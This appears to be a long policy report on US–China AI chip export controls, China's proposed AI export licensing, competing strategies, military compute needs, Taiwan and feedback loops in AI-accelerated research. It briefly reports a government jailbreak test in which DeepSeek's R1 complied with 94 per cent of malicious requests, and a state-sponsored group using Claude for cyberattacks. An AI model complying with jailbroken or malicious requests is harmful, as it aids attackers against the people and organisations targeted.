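The refusal is expensive for Chinese companies. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $920,000) on the unofficial market, three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia chip that American rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion. If Beijing lets these in, China will still depend on Nvidia for much of its inference, despite having kept out the company's better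 chips.

China's refusal to buy Nvidia's chips gives it little leverage over the United States, because Nvidia can sell them elsewhere while demand is so high. But the refusal weakens the American argument that selling older chips will keep China dependent, since Beijing can decide how many to accept.

### Keeping AI technology in China

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of exports that are banned or need a licence. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the official announcement, says that 23 of them concern AI. The banned exports would include tools that use AI to write malicious code and core technology from models trained on the most sensitive national data. Exports that would need a licence include designs for stacked AI chips and methods of finding software flaws with AI.

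The thresholds for large models appear in 荣智慧's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine 南风窗. A model's core technology would need a licence if the model took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters or ranked among the world's ten most capable. The American diffusion rule used the same compute threshold for closed models. Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and Ernie 5.0 exceed the parameter threshold. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and took only about a tenth of the threshold compute to train, but its core technology would still need a licence because of the model's ranking.

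The proposal would not affect technology that developers have already published, so anyone could keep using the parameters of K3 and V4-Pro. New open-source releases would need a licence, but in answers to reporters MOFCOM promised to grant these automatically, almost as soon as the developer files the form. The burden on developers would be small, but Beijing would get advance notice of each major release and a clear opportunity to block it. Foreign customers could still use restricted models through apps and online services, because the ministry does not count this as exporting the technology.

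Chinese companies that have chips manufactured abroad would also get automatic licences, which suggests Beijing does not want to interrupt production that China's own factories cannot handle.

One part of the policy, a registration requirement, took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they sell or license any of the listed technologies abroad, or before a foreign owner takes control of them. The requirement covers deals already under way and will apply until the final list takes effect. The consultation closed on 15 November.

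MOFCOM calls the revision routine and says it does not target any country. 荣智慧 links it to Manus, an AI-agent company that moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the sale in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. Registering changes of ownership would let officials intervene earlier in such cases. China first put AI technologies on the list in August 2020, before the chip controls and three weeks after Trump ordered a ban on dealings with TikTok's owner, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. Rivalry with the United States clearly influences the policy, but the evidence that the chip controls caused this revision is weak.

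The AI controls give China little leverage over American developers, who have better models. They could matter more to companies and governments that rely on Chinese open-weight models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Beijing discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such limits would hurt Chinese developers, because open releases let foreign customers run their models without using China's scarce chips. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, industry participants have warned regulators that tighter rules could slow innovation and limit adoption abroad.

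## What strategies have Washington and Beijing built on access to chips?

Americans who want to use chips as leverage over China disagree about how. Some want the largest possible technological lead, while others want to sell China enough weaker chips to keep it dependent. Anthropic wants a lead of one to two years by 2028, while a group of researchers and executives would rather deter every country from seeking dominance. The Trump administration has tightened some controls, relaxed others and used chips in trade talks. China's strategy is to make its own chips and spread AI through its economy and armed forces, and most of that strategy predates the October 2022 export controls. China's best-documented military uses of AI need few chips, so the controls restrict them very little.

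### As large a lead as possible

American officials once aimed to stay a couple of generations of technology ahead of competitors. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, called this a "sliding scale" and replaced it with the goal of the largest possible lead in advanced chips. He argued that a few technologies speed up progress in all the others, so a lead in computing would spread to weapons, medicine and energy. He also said Russia had resorted to putting dishwasher chips in military equipment after Western sanctions, and concluded that controls could wear down an adversary's forces as well as protect American secrets.

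Lessons from Russia apply poorly to China, which makes many of its own chips and supplies materials that American factories need. Sullivan (2026) takes more account of this difference in *The Tech High Ground*, describing a contest with no end date in which China can gain power by controlling inputs such as processed rare earths, even without leading in every technology. He still opposes relaxing the chip controls and favours a "small yard, high fence", meaning tight limits on a few sensitive technologies.

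This doctrine is flawed because it doesn't define how large a lead is enough. The controls have expanded from chips and chipmaking tools to memory and rented computing power, and each addition followed logically from the one before. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* recommends controlling a narrower, more clearly defined set of technologies, with regular updates to the thresholds and permanent technical advisers. The doctrine also works only if successive governments keep to it, and Sullivan has admitted that his team did not consider that the United States might roll back its own controls.

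### Selling enough to keep China dependent

In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build "so they keep buying our chips", according to Rabello's *Lutnick* (2025). He described the H20 as Nvidia's fourth-best chip. The reasoning is that developers who use Nvidia's chips write software for them, so switching is expensive. If they can't buy from Nvidia, their money and engineering work help Huawei instead. David Sacks, then an AI adviser to Trump, applied similar reasoning to the whole world. He attacked the diffusion rule for restricting the spread of American technology, according to CNAS's *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race* (2025).

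Nvidia earns money from every such sale, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, did much to persuade Washington. Huang resigned in November 2026 but returned 11 days later, on 23 November, after Trump publicly called for his return. Trump owns between $11 million and $55 million of Nvidia stock, according to a Reuters review cited in China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026). The White House says that outside institutions manage his investments and that he cannot influence them.

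The strategy requires a chip that is better than Huawei's but too weak to let China catch up, and such a chip may not exist. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) objected that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese chipmakers could produce. The H20 does have faster memory than Huawei's 910C, at 4.0 terabytes a second against about 3.2, but the 910C does 16-bit arithmetic about five times as fast. The H200 beats the 910C on both measures, but selling it to China gives up much of the American advantage in arithmetic per chip.

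China can also refuse to buy Nvidia's chips, even when its companies want them. Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders* cites a *Financial Times* report that Lutnick's talk of getting Chinese developers "addicted" insulted Chinese leaders and intensified their move away from foreign chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s because it was building up its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

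### A lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic expects that by 2028 AI could amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center", and that whoever builds it first will shape the rules for its use. It fears that China's government could use such systems for surveillance and repression that now require large numbers of people. A lead of one or two years would also give defenders time to fix software before China had a model that could attack it. Anthropic thinks the lead would then grow, because the best models would help build their successors.

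The measures it recommends would help its own business, and their success depends on when the most powerful AI systems arrive. If they arrive well after 2028, China may have built up its chip production by then, and if they arrive sooner, new controls may take effect too late.

Anthropic also argues that a close race with China pushes developers to release models without enough testing. But Anthropic's closest competitors are American, and a longer lead over China would not stop OpenAI or Google from releasing a model first. American developers would need rules or an agreement among themselves to use the extra time to make models safer, and chip controls provide neither.

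### Deterring any bid for dominance

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang then ran the defence contractor Scale AI. They assume that a country with sole control of AI far beyond human ability could overpower all others. Rivals would therefore try to stop any country from building it, first by spying and cyberattacks on training runs and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Each country would know this and hold back from building it. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

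Under their plan, governments would use chip controls mainly to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and rogue states, and would track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material. The United States would also build more chip factories at home to depend less on Taiwan. The plan advises against a secret American crash programme because China would probably discover it and respond.

This conflicts with Anthropic's proposal, because Beijing could see an American lead of two years and growing as the bid for dominance that it should sabotage. Deterrence also has a serious weakness, because AI improves gradually inside private data centres, where progress is harder to see than a missile launch, and nobody has defined the point at which a model becomes intolerable. A rival could attack over an ordinary training run or wait until it was too late. Sabotage might also cause only a short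 delay, because a developer can keep copies of its code and parameters elsewhere.

### Does racing weaken safety and cooperation?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that fear of losing to China has become an excuse for removing safety rules. In May 2025, for example, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race, but the ban never became law. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that a lead gained this way would not last, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. Once the other country caught up, both would have the same dangerous technology and fewer safeguards.

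Percentage gaps can make models look closer than they are, and leads might last longer if Washington stopped distillation and chip rental. Abiri's argument is about deregulation, and a government can limit chip exports while strictly regulating its own developers. In 2025 the Trump administration came closer to the reverse, opposing AI regulation at home while allowing more chip sales to China.

Anthropic agrees that a close race is bad for safety but concludes that the United States should widen its lead. It notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, while American models complied with 8 per cent. These are good reasons to worry about Chinese models, but they don't show that a longer American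 lead would make Chinese developers more careful. A company short of chips may be even less willing to use them for safety tests.

Other critics worry that the controls make cooperation harder. The day after Washington tightened its chip rules in October 2023, China published its Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". Still, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The controls have not prevented cooperation, but neither agreement limits what AI developers may build. It is impossible to tell whether the two countries would have agreed on more without the controls.

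### China's strategy in its own documents

Chinese leaders set most of their aims for chips and AI years before the 2022 controls, and later plans mainly added targets and urgency:

| Aim | Before October 2022 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reliance in chips | State projects for chip design and manufacturing in the 2006 science plan; technological self-reliance as a "strategic support" for development in the 2021 five-year plan | Call for "extraordinary measures" on chips and other core technologies in the October 2025 proposals for the next five-year plan |
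| AI throughout the economy | World leadership in AI by 2030, in the 2017 AI plan | AI Plus plan of August 2025, with targets for the use of AI agents and devices of over 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030 |
| Open-source AI | Open source as a basic principle of the 2017 AI plan | Support for open-source projects with international influence, and university credit for contributing to them, in the AI Plus plan |
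| "Intelligentised" warfare | Forecast of intelligent warfare in the 2019 defence white paper | Faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces, in Xi's report to the October 2022 Party Congress |

The party had spent months preparing Xi's report, which he delivered nine days after the first chip rule, so the rule is unlikely to have changed the report's military aims. Earlier American actions, such as the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, may have influenced some of the older plans, but the 2006 and 2017 plans predate those restrictions.

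China's pursuit of self-reliance does not mean that it wants to trade less, since Xi called in an April 2020 speech for making international supply chains more dependent on China to deter foreigners from cutting off supplies. This fits Sullivan's description of a country that wants to become less dependent on other countries while making them rely on it more.

Under AI Plus, China can benefit from models slightly behind the best if its factories, hospitals and offices adopt them faster than those abroad. Anthropic accepts that wide adoption could make up for weaker models. Open-source releases help because many companies can use the model produced by one expensive training run.

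Parts of Beijing's strategy also conflict. AI Plus needs more inference chips than Chinese factories can make, yet Beijing limits imports. Its proposed export licences for AI technology could also discourage the foreign users it hopes to attract with open-source models.

### Which military uses need the most compute?

Slotkin (2025), a Democratic senator, wrote to Lutnick that every chip sent to China narrows the gap between the two countries' armed forces. She compared H20 sales to giving the Soviet Union nuclear material. But military uses of AI differ enormously in how much computing power they need:

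| Military use | Computing power needed | Effect of the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising targets from a drone | One small chip on board | Very little |
| Summarising intelligence or drafting plans with an open-weight model | One server to a few dozen | Very little |
| Simulating nuclear weapons | A supercomputer with high-precision arithmetic | Some, though older machines can do much of the work |
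| Searching large amounts of satellite imagery and video | Many inference chips | Some |
| Finding unknown software flaws with the most capable models | A leading training run, then many inference chips | Potentially large |

DeepSeek-V3, for example, takes up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it fits in the 768 gigabytes of memory on one server with eight H20s. If 10,000 staff officers each had it write 100,000 tokens a day, it would have to produce about 11,600 tokens a second, which seven H800s could do at the average speed DeepSeek reported. Even with ten times as many chips for busy periods, the army would need fewer than 100. The government could take these from civilian users, so a national shortage would hurt companies long before it hurt the army.

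There is good evidence that the Chinese army wants commercial AI models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the army's Academy of Military Science had adapted a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama for military questions. In October 2025 Reuters found a dozen army procurement notices that mentioned DeepSeek, and reported that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's models. Anthropic says the army is buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. Procurement notices and product launches show what the army wants to buy, but they are weak evidence of how well the systems would work in a war.

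Huang has argued that China's army would avoid American chips because Washington could cut off the supply. But Reuters found 2025 patent filings in which Chinese military researchers described using Nvidia's A100.

In cyberattacks, access to models can matter more than access to chips. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's Claude model to target about 30 organisations. The attackers needed no advanced chips of their own, because the model ran on Anthropic's computing power.

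The controls could have their largest military effect on the most capable models, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. If the controls delay a Chinese equivalent by six months, American companies will have six more months to repair their software. This benefit is temporary and depends on how fast the repairs reach power stations, hospitals and other users.

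### Do the controls make a war over Taiwan more likely?

The export controls could make a war over Taiwan more likely. If China could freely buy the AI chips TSMC makes there, it would lose a vital supply in a war that destroyed the factories. The controls have already cut off much of that supply, so China has less to lose. A war would also hurt American AI developers more than Chinese ones, because Nvidia would lose most of its output, while Huawei, which now relies mainly on SMIC, might keep much of its own. Chinese leaders who expected to fall ever further behind might also prefer to act early.

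Seizing the factories would probably gain China little. The factories need foreign spare parts, chemicals and engineers, and ASML can reportedly disable its most advanced machines remotely. The United States would also keep its existing chips, which make up most of the world's stock.

Supporters of the controls argue that weaker Chinese forces make war less likely. Sullivan (2026) says that Washington's top military priority is deterring an attack on Taiwan, and wants the American military to adopt AI faster for that purpose. Anthropic expects that an overwhelming American advantage in AI would deter aggression. But the two sides would do much of their fighting with drones, ships and missiles, few of which need the chips that Washington restricts.

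China still depends on Taiwan for some advanced chips too. TSMC makes Xiaomi's most advanced phone processor, for example. More importantly, a war would damage far more of China's economy than its chip supply. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war would cost the world about $10 trillion, or a tenth of annual output, and cut China's output by about a sixth.

Beijing's claim to Taiwan is also much older than the controls, and Beijing set the army's 2027 modernisation goal in 2020. Both arguments about chips are plausible, but both effects probably matter less than Taiwanese politics, the military balance and whether Beijing expects the United States to fight.

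### Chips in the talks between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The first two meetings produced a joint Board of Trade, a plan for tariff cuts and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

The Shenzhen meeting ended without an announced deal on chips, and the American rule on rented computing power took effect the same day. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that China's official summary left out chip controls, rare earths and the truce. Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence.

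Bessent also said the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI. This would extend the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons to major military operations, but he described no way to check compliance. China's summary contained a vaguer pledge to cooperate more on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

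Before the summit, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington enforced the new rule, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026). The ministry has not yet carried out the threat. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, according to *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (The Straits Times, 2026). Xi also has domestic reasons to avoid a crisis, since he is expected to seek a fourth term at a party congress in 2027.

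The November rule may have been partly a bargaining move, since Trump has threatened or imposed technology restrictions before previous high-level meetings. The Nvidia scandal and Republican losses in the midterm elections had also strengthened American officials who wanted tighter controls. Trump can now bargain over how strictly to enforce the rule. The Straits Times cites a forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggling. Lenient enforcement could therefore be worth more to Beijing than another batch of H200s.

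Bresnick (2026) warns in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* that Washington may be giving up a long-term technological advantage for short-term stability. Bargaining over the controls also makes it harder to convince allies that the controls are essential to security. One argument for a deal is that a shortage of rare earths can close American factories within weeks, while the harm from selling an older chip is slower and less certain.

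China has delivered only part of what the United States wanted in return. AsiaOne reports that China is on track to meet its soybean pledge for 2026 but has made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases, and that rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the 2025 trade war. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said that Beijing had learned to fulfil promises step by step. This lets Beijing withhold the rest if Washington tightens the controls again.

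Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they are expected to discuss extending the truce. If the defence bill's ban on Blackwell sales becomes law, Trump can still offer H200 licences and lenient enforcement.

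## Do these effects reinforce one another over time?

Five feedback loops could strengthen or weaken the controls over time, but only one has strong evidence behind it. In that loop, AI models speed up AI research at American developers, which makes each of their chips more valuable. This has not yet visibly widened their lead over China, probably because Chinese rivals still learn new methods quickly. Each of the other four loops has at least one weak link. Huawei is short of memory chips, Chinese developers are short of AI chips, cheap electricity hardly affects what buyers choose, and each government still depends on the other's exports.

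### Two kinds of feedback

Feedback occurs when a change has effects that eventually alter the thing that changed first. Reinforcing feedback adds to the original change, as when interest on savings earns more interest. Balancing feedback counteracts it, as when a thermostat turns off the heating once a room is warm.

Reinforcing feedback does not always run away. If each trip round the loop adds a share r of the previous change, the total effect is

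1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

times the original change, as long as r is less than 1. An r of 0.3 makes a change 1.4 times as large in the end, and an r of 0.8 makes it five times as large. If r is 1 or more, the change keeps growing until something else stops it. The strengths of the links multiply to give r, so one weak link can make a whole loop weak.

In the table below, "measured" means someone has observed the link in data, but has not always shown that the controls caused it. "Plausible" means the link has a reasonable mechanism but only indirect evidence. "Unsupported" means there is no good evidence for the link, or the evidence points the other way.

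| Loop | Link | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | More compute pays for more experiments and AI agents | Measured |
| | AI agents speed up research | Measured, mainly at one company |
| | Faster research widens the lead over China | Plausible |
| Lost sales | Huawei gains customers that Nvidia loses | Measured |
| | Revenue and experience improve Huawei's chips | Plausible |
| | Better Huawei chips weaken later controls | Plausible |
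| | Lost sales reduce American research | Unsupported |
| Rebound | Efficient methods make each AI task cheaper | Measured |
| | Lower cost increases use | Plausible; size unknown |
| | More use increases demand for chips and power | Measured |
| Subsidised power | Inefficient chips lead to electricity discounts | Measured |
| | Discounts increase sales of those chips | Unsupported |
| Counter-controls | American controls lead to Chinese ones | Measured |
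| | Chinese controls push American partners closer together | Plausible |
| | Closer blocs adopt tighter controls | Unsupported |

### AI research that speeds itself up

A developer can use extra compute to run more experiments, or to run AI agents that write code and carry out experiments. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of tasks that involved writing code to serve models.

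These agents use a lot of compute. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, enough to rent 50 H800s around the clock at $2 an hour each. At that rate, 200 researchers would need 10,000 chips, about five times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. The real number is lower because list prices include a profit margin, but a company with a few thousand chips would struggle to use agents this heavily.

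The best evidence that agents speed up research as a whole comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR is confident faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found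 most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. If training compute, the other part of effective compute, grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, and Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times. Finding methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, then

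pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

To allow for uncertainty, Cotra assumes that discovery is 2 to 3 times as fast. This would require 4 to 9 times as much labour if experiment compute followed its earlier trend. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so she puts the current labour multiplier at around 10. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12.

Under the same formula, automating research makes a chip shortage more harmful. With human researchers, a tenfold cut in compute slows discovery by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. If AI agents do all the work, the labour also depends on chips, so the same cut slows discovery by a factor of ten.

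Work that AI cannot yet do limits the gain. Kwa, a METR researcher, notes that faster coding helps little if other work is a strict bottleneck. If that work takes half of researchers' time, even instant coding can at most double their output. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. Developers can shorten the wait by letting AI make more decisions. The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

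OpenAI's data on pretraining loss look even more dramatic but are weaker evidence. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. One possible explanation, which gw (2026) argues for in *gw's Shortform*, is that two years of human research produced results all at once, just as OpenAI was able to scale up pretraining again. Two broader indices of model ability show no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining loss leaves out post-training, which accounted for nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025.

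Revenue strengthens the loop because leading AI companies spend much of it on more compute. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Chinese developers earn far less and cannot legally buy the best chips, so this effect is much weaker in China.

The companies expect an early lead to compound "into a durable lead in AI itself" (quoted in Pistillo et al.). So far, the gap between public American and Chinese models provides no clearer evidence of this than it did in early 2025. But the acceleration is only about a year old, and the strongest American models are not public.

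### Do lost sales strengthen Huawei and weaken American firms?

Critics of the controls describe a loop in which Huawei wins Nvidia's customers and uses the money and experience to make better chips, which makes the next control less effective. Huawei has gained customers, partly because Beijing also discourages buying from Nvidia.

Huawei's output depends more on memory than on revenue. Epoch AI expects the company to make 320,000 Ascend 950DT chips in 2026, which would bring in $6.4 billion at the $20,000 per chip that Epoch assumes. By comparison, Huawei spent about $25 billion on research in 2024, and CSIS estimates that China's public funding for semiconductors since 2014 totals $150 billion.

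Experience could matter more, especially for software. DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Ascend chips, but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Such failures could help Huawei, according to Epoch AI, because developers find faults in the software, Huawei fixes them and designs its next chip accordingly, and better chips attract more developers. The Ascend 950 already supports a style of programming similar to Nvidia's, which makes existing code easier to adapt.

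Software can greatly affect how much work a chip does. On the same type of Nvidia rack, one program for serving models produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip and another produced 9,228. But even if Huawei doubled the useful work it got from every chip, its 2026 output would amount to less than 8 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers the software loop to be at an early stage.

This loop could weaken the controls most in chipmaking tools. CSIS reports that Chinese scientists have built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, with help from former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. A working prototype is far from a machine that can print millions of chips reliably, and Epoch AI does not expect China's own advanced lithography to be ready until after 2030. If China succeeds, the most effective current control will lose much of its force.

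The other half of the argument is that lost sales leave American companies with less money for research. Nvidia's accounts do not show this. Its sales to China, including Hong Kong, rose from $5.8 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $17.1 billion two years later, although their share of its revenue fell from 21 to 13 per cent. Its research spending rose from $7.3 billion to $12.9 billion over the same period. If Nvidia had lost all its Chinese sales in the later year and cut research in proportion, it would have spent about $1.7 billion less on research, which is less than half of that year's increase in research spending.

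American toolmakers have more reason to worry because Chinese factories are "designing out" their machines, replacing them with others even where the controls still allow purchases. Toolmakers told CSIS in 2025 that their sales to China were often still rising, but much more slowly than they would have otherwise. These are the companies' own judgements, and slower sales growth does not show that they have cut research. The AI boom also makes the cost of lost customers hard to see.

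### Does efficient AI use more chips and power?

When a technology becomes more efficient, people often use more of it, which cancels part of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. If use grows so much that total consumption rises, the result is the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

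Suppose the energy needed for an AI task falls by a factor of f, and use rises by f^e as a result. Total energy use then changes by a factor of

f^(e − 1)

If the elasticity of AI use with respect to energy efficiency (e) is 0.5, a tenfold fall in energy per task raises the number of tasks 3.2-fold and cuts total energy use by about two-thirds. Total energy use rises only if e is greater than 1.

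The IEA reports that electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025, while the energy used per task fell about tenfold. These figures imply that the data centres did roughly 15 times as much work, measured in tasks of fixed difficulty. If lower cost caused all of that growth, e would be about 1.18, which is high enough for the Jevons paradox.

But AI models also improved, and the main providers reported three times as many active users. If those users would have come anyway, lower cost explains only a fivefold increase in use, and e is 0.7. In that case, electricity use would have tripled without the efficiency gains instead of rising by half, so efficiency may have saved a great deal of power.

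In January 2025, Nvidia lost about $590 billion of market value in one day because investors feared that DeepSeek's efficient methods would reduce demand for chips. Nvidia's revenue nevertheless rose by well over half in the following financial year. Most of that growth had other causes, but efficient Chinese methods did not stop it.

The rebound is limited in China because chips are scarce and extra demand cannot quickly produce more of them. If Moonshot halves the compute it needs per token, it can serve twice as many customers on the same chips and use about the same electricity. The IEA expects the worldwide shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last at least until the end of 2027, so supply also limits the rebound elsewhere. But high memory prices give CXMT another reason to expand, which would eventually ease Huawei's shortage.

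### Does subsidised power help inefficient chips?

Chinese local governments give electricity discounts to data centres that use domestic chips, but these discounts would form a reinforcing loop only if they increased sales of those chips. There is no good evidence that they do, since the discounts save less than 2 per cent of a system's price each year and Huawei already has a backlog of orders.

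The electricity discounts could matter more once Huawei has spare chips and must compete for customers. They would still be affordable. All of Huawei's 2026 chips together could use 20 TWh a year, and halving a price of $56 per megawatt-hour for that electricity would cost about $560 million a year. Subsidies might also reduce the pressure on Huawei to make its chips more efficient, but limits on memory and transistor density already give it strong reasons to do so.

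### Do controls and counter-controls escalate?

China has responded to American controls with its own several times, sometimes within days. Washington and its partners have often then eased their controls rather than tightening them, which interrupts the cycle of retaliation. The United States and China both suspended measures within weeks of China's October 2025 rare-earth controls, and China extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban even after the November 2026 rule on chip rental.

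Mutual dependence explains much of this restraint. A full ban on rare earths would quickly hurt American factories, and with a complete break in trade, China would lose customers and parts for its chipmaking machines. So far this dependence has acted as balancing feedback, because each escalation makes the next one more damaging.

That balance could weaken as each side finds other suppliers. The United States and its partners are paying for new rare-earth plants, while China is replacing foreign chipmaking tools. If both succeed, each will have less to lose from a new restriction in the 2030s, so escalation could become easier just as the existing controls lose their effect.

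The evidence that counter-controls lead to tighter blocs comes mostly from timing. The first members joined Pax Silica in December 2025, two months after China announced its broadest rare-earth controls. The IEA notes that trade restrictions have affected minerals for power electronics and batteries for data centres, which gives governments another reason to seek secure suppliers. But closer cooperation on supplies has not yet produced tighter joint controls. The coalition has no common list of restricted goods, and the Netherlands still resists American demands on chipmaking tools.

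### When does a compute lead compound?

Faster research helps a leader only as long as its rivals do not have the results. Methods reach rivals through papers, released models, employees who change jobs, distillation and theft. A small model shows how much this leakage matters. It compares a leader with a follower that has a tenth as much compute, and measures the leader's advantage in methods in doublings. A lead of 1 means that the leader's methods are twice as efficient, and a lead of 2 means four times. Each year,

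next lead = (1 − leakage) × (lead + d + k × lead)

Here d is the lead that extra research compute adds in a year. The term k × lead is the further gain from automation, which grows with the lead because a leader with better methods also has better AI agents for its research. Leakage is the share of the resulting lead that the follower obtains by the end of the year.

If the leader's methods become three times as efficient each year, they gain 1.6 doublings a year. Under the square-root rule above, the follower's own research gains 0.5 doublings a year, so d is 1.1. The leader and the follower start with equally good methods, and both increase their physical compute 4.1-fold a year. The follower's initial lag of about 11 months is therefore due entirely to having less compute.

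| Leakage | k | Lead in methods after 5 years | Lead in the long run | Lag after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 12 months |
| 80% | 0.5 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 12 months |
| 20% | 0 | 7.8 times | 21 times | 21 months |
| 20% | 0.5 | 94 times | No limit | 21 months |

With high leakage, the follower stays about a year behind. With low leakage and no automation effect, the lag grows but eventually settles at about 26 months. The lead compounds without limit only if

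k > leakage / (1 − leakage)

With 20 per cent leakage, k has to exceed 0.25. With 80 per cent leakage, it has to exceed 4.

In both cases with low leakage, the lag after five years is 21 months, but the lead in methods is 12 times as large in the case with automation. The leader improves much faster in that case, so 21 months of its progress covers a much larger difference in efficiency. The lag in months can therefore stay stable while the lead in methods compounds.

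The model also suggests that chip controls and secrecy strengthen each other. Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 range from a 3-fold to a 17-fold American lead in computing power. Going from 3-fold to 17-fold directly adds 2.5 doublings to the lead in effective compute. With no automation effect, the resulting change in research adds about 2 more doublings in the long run if leakage is 20 per cent, but only 0.1 if it is 80 per cent.

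Nobody has measured leakage or k, and both can change. Patel and Han's results give a rough idea of how much progress is public. They found gains of 3.7-fold from published model designs and 12-fold from public data. If these gains multiply, anyone could have improved efficiency 44-fold between 2019 and 2025, or about 1.9-fold a year. On a log scale, that is more than half of a threefold annual gain. But their experiments were small, and the leading developers now publish less. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's report removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

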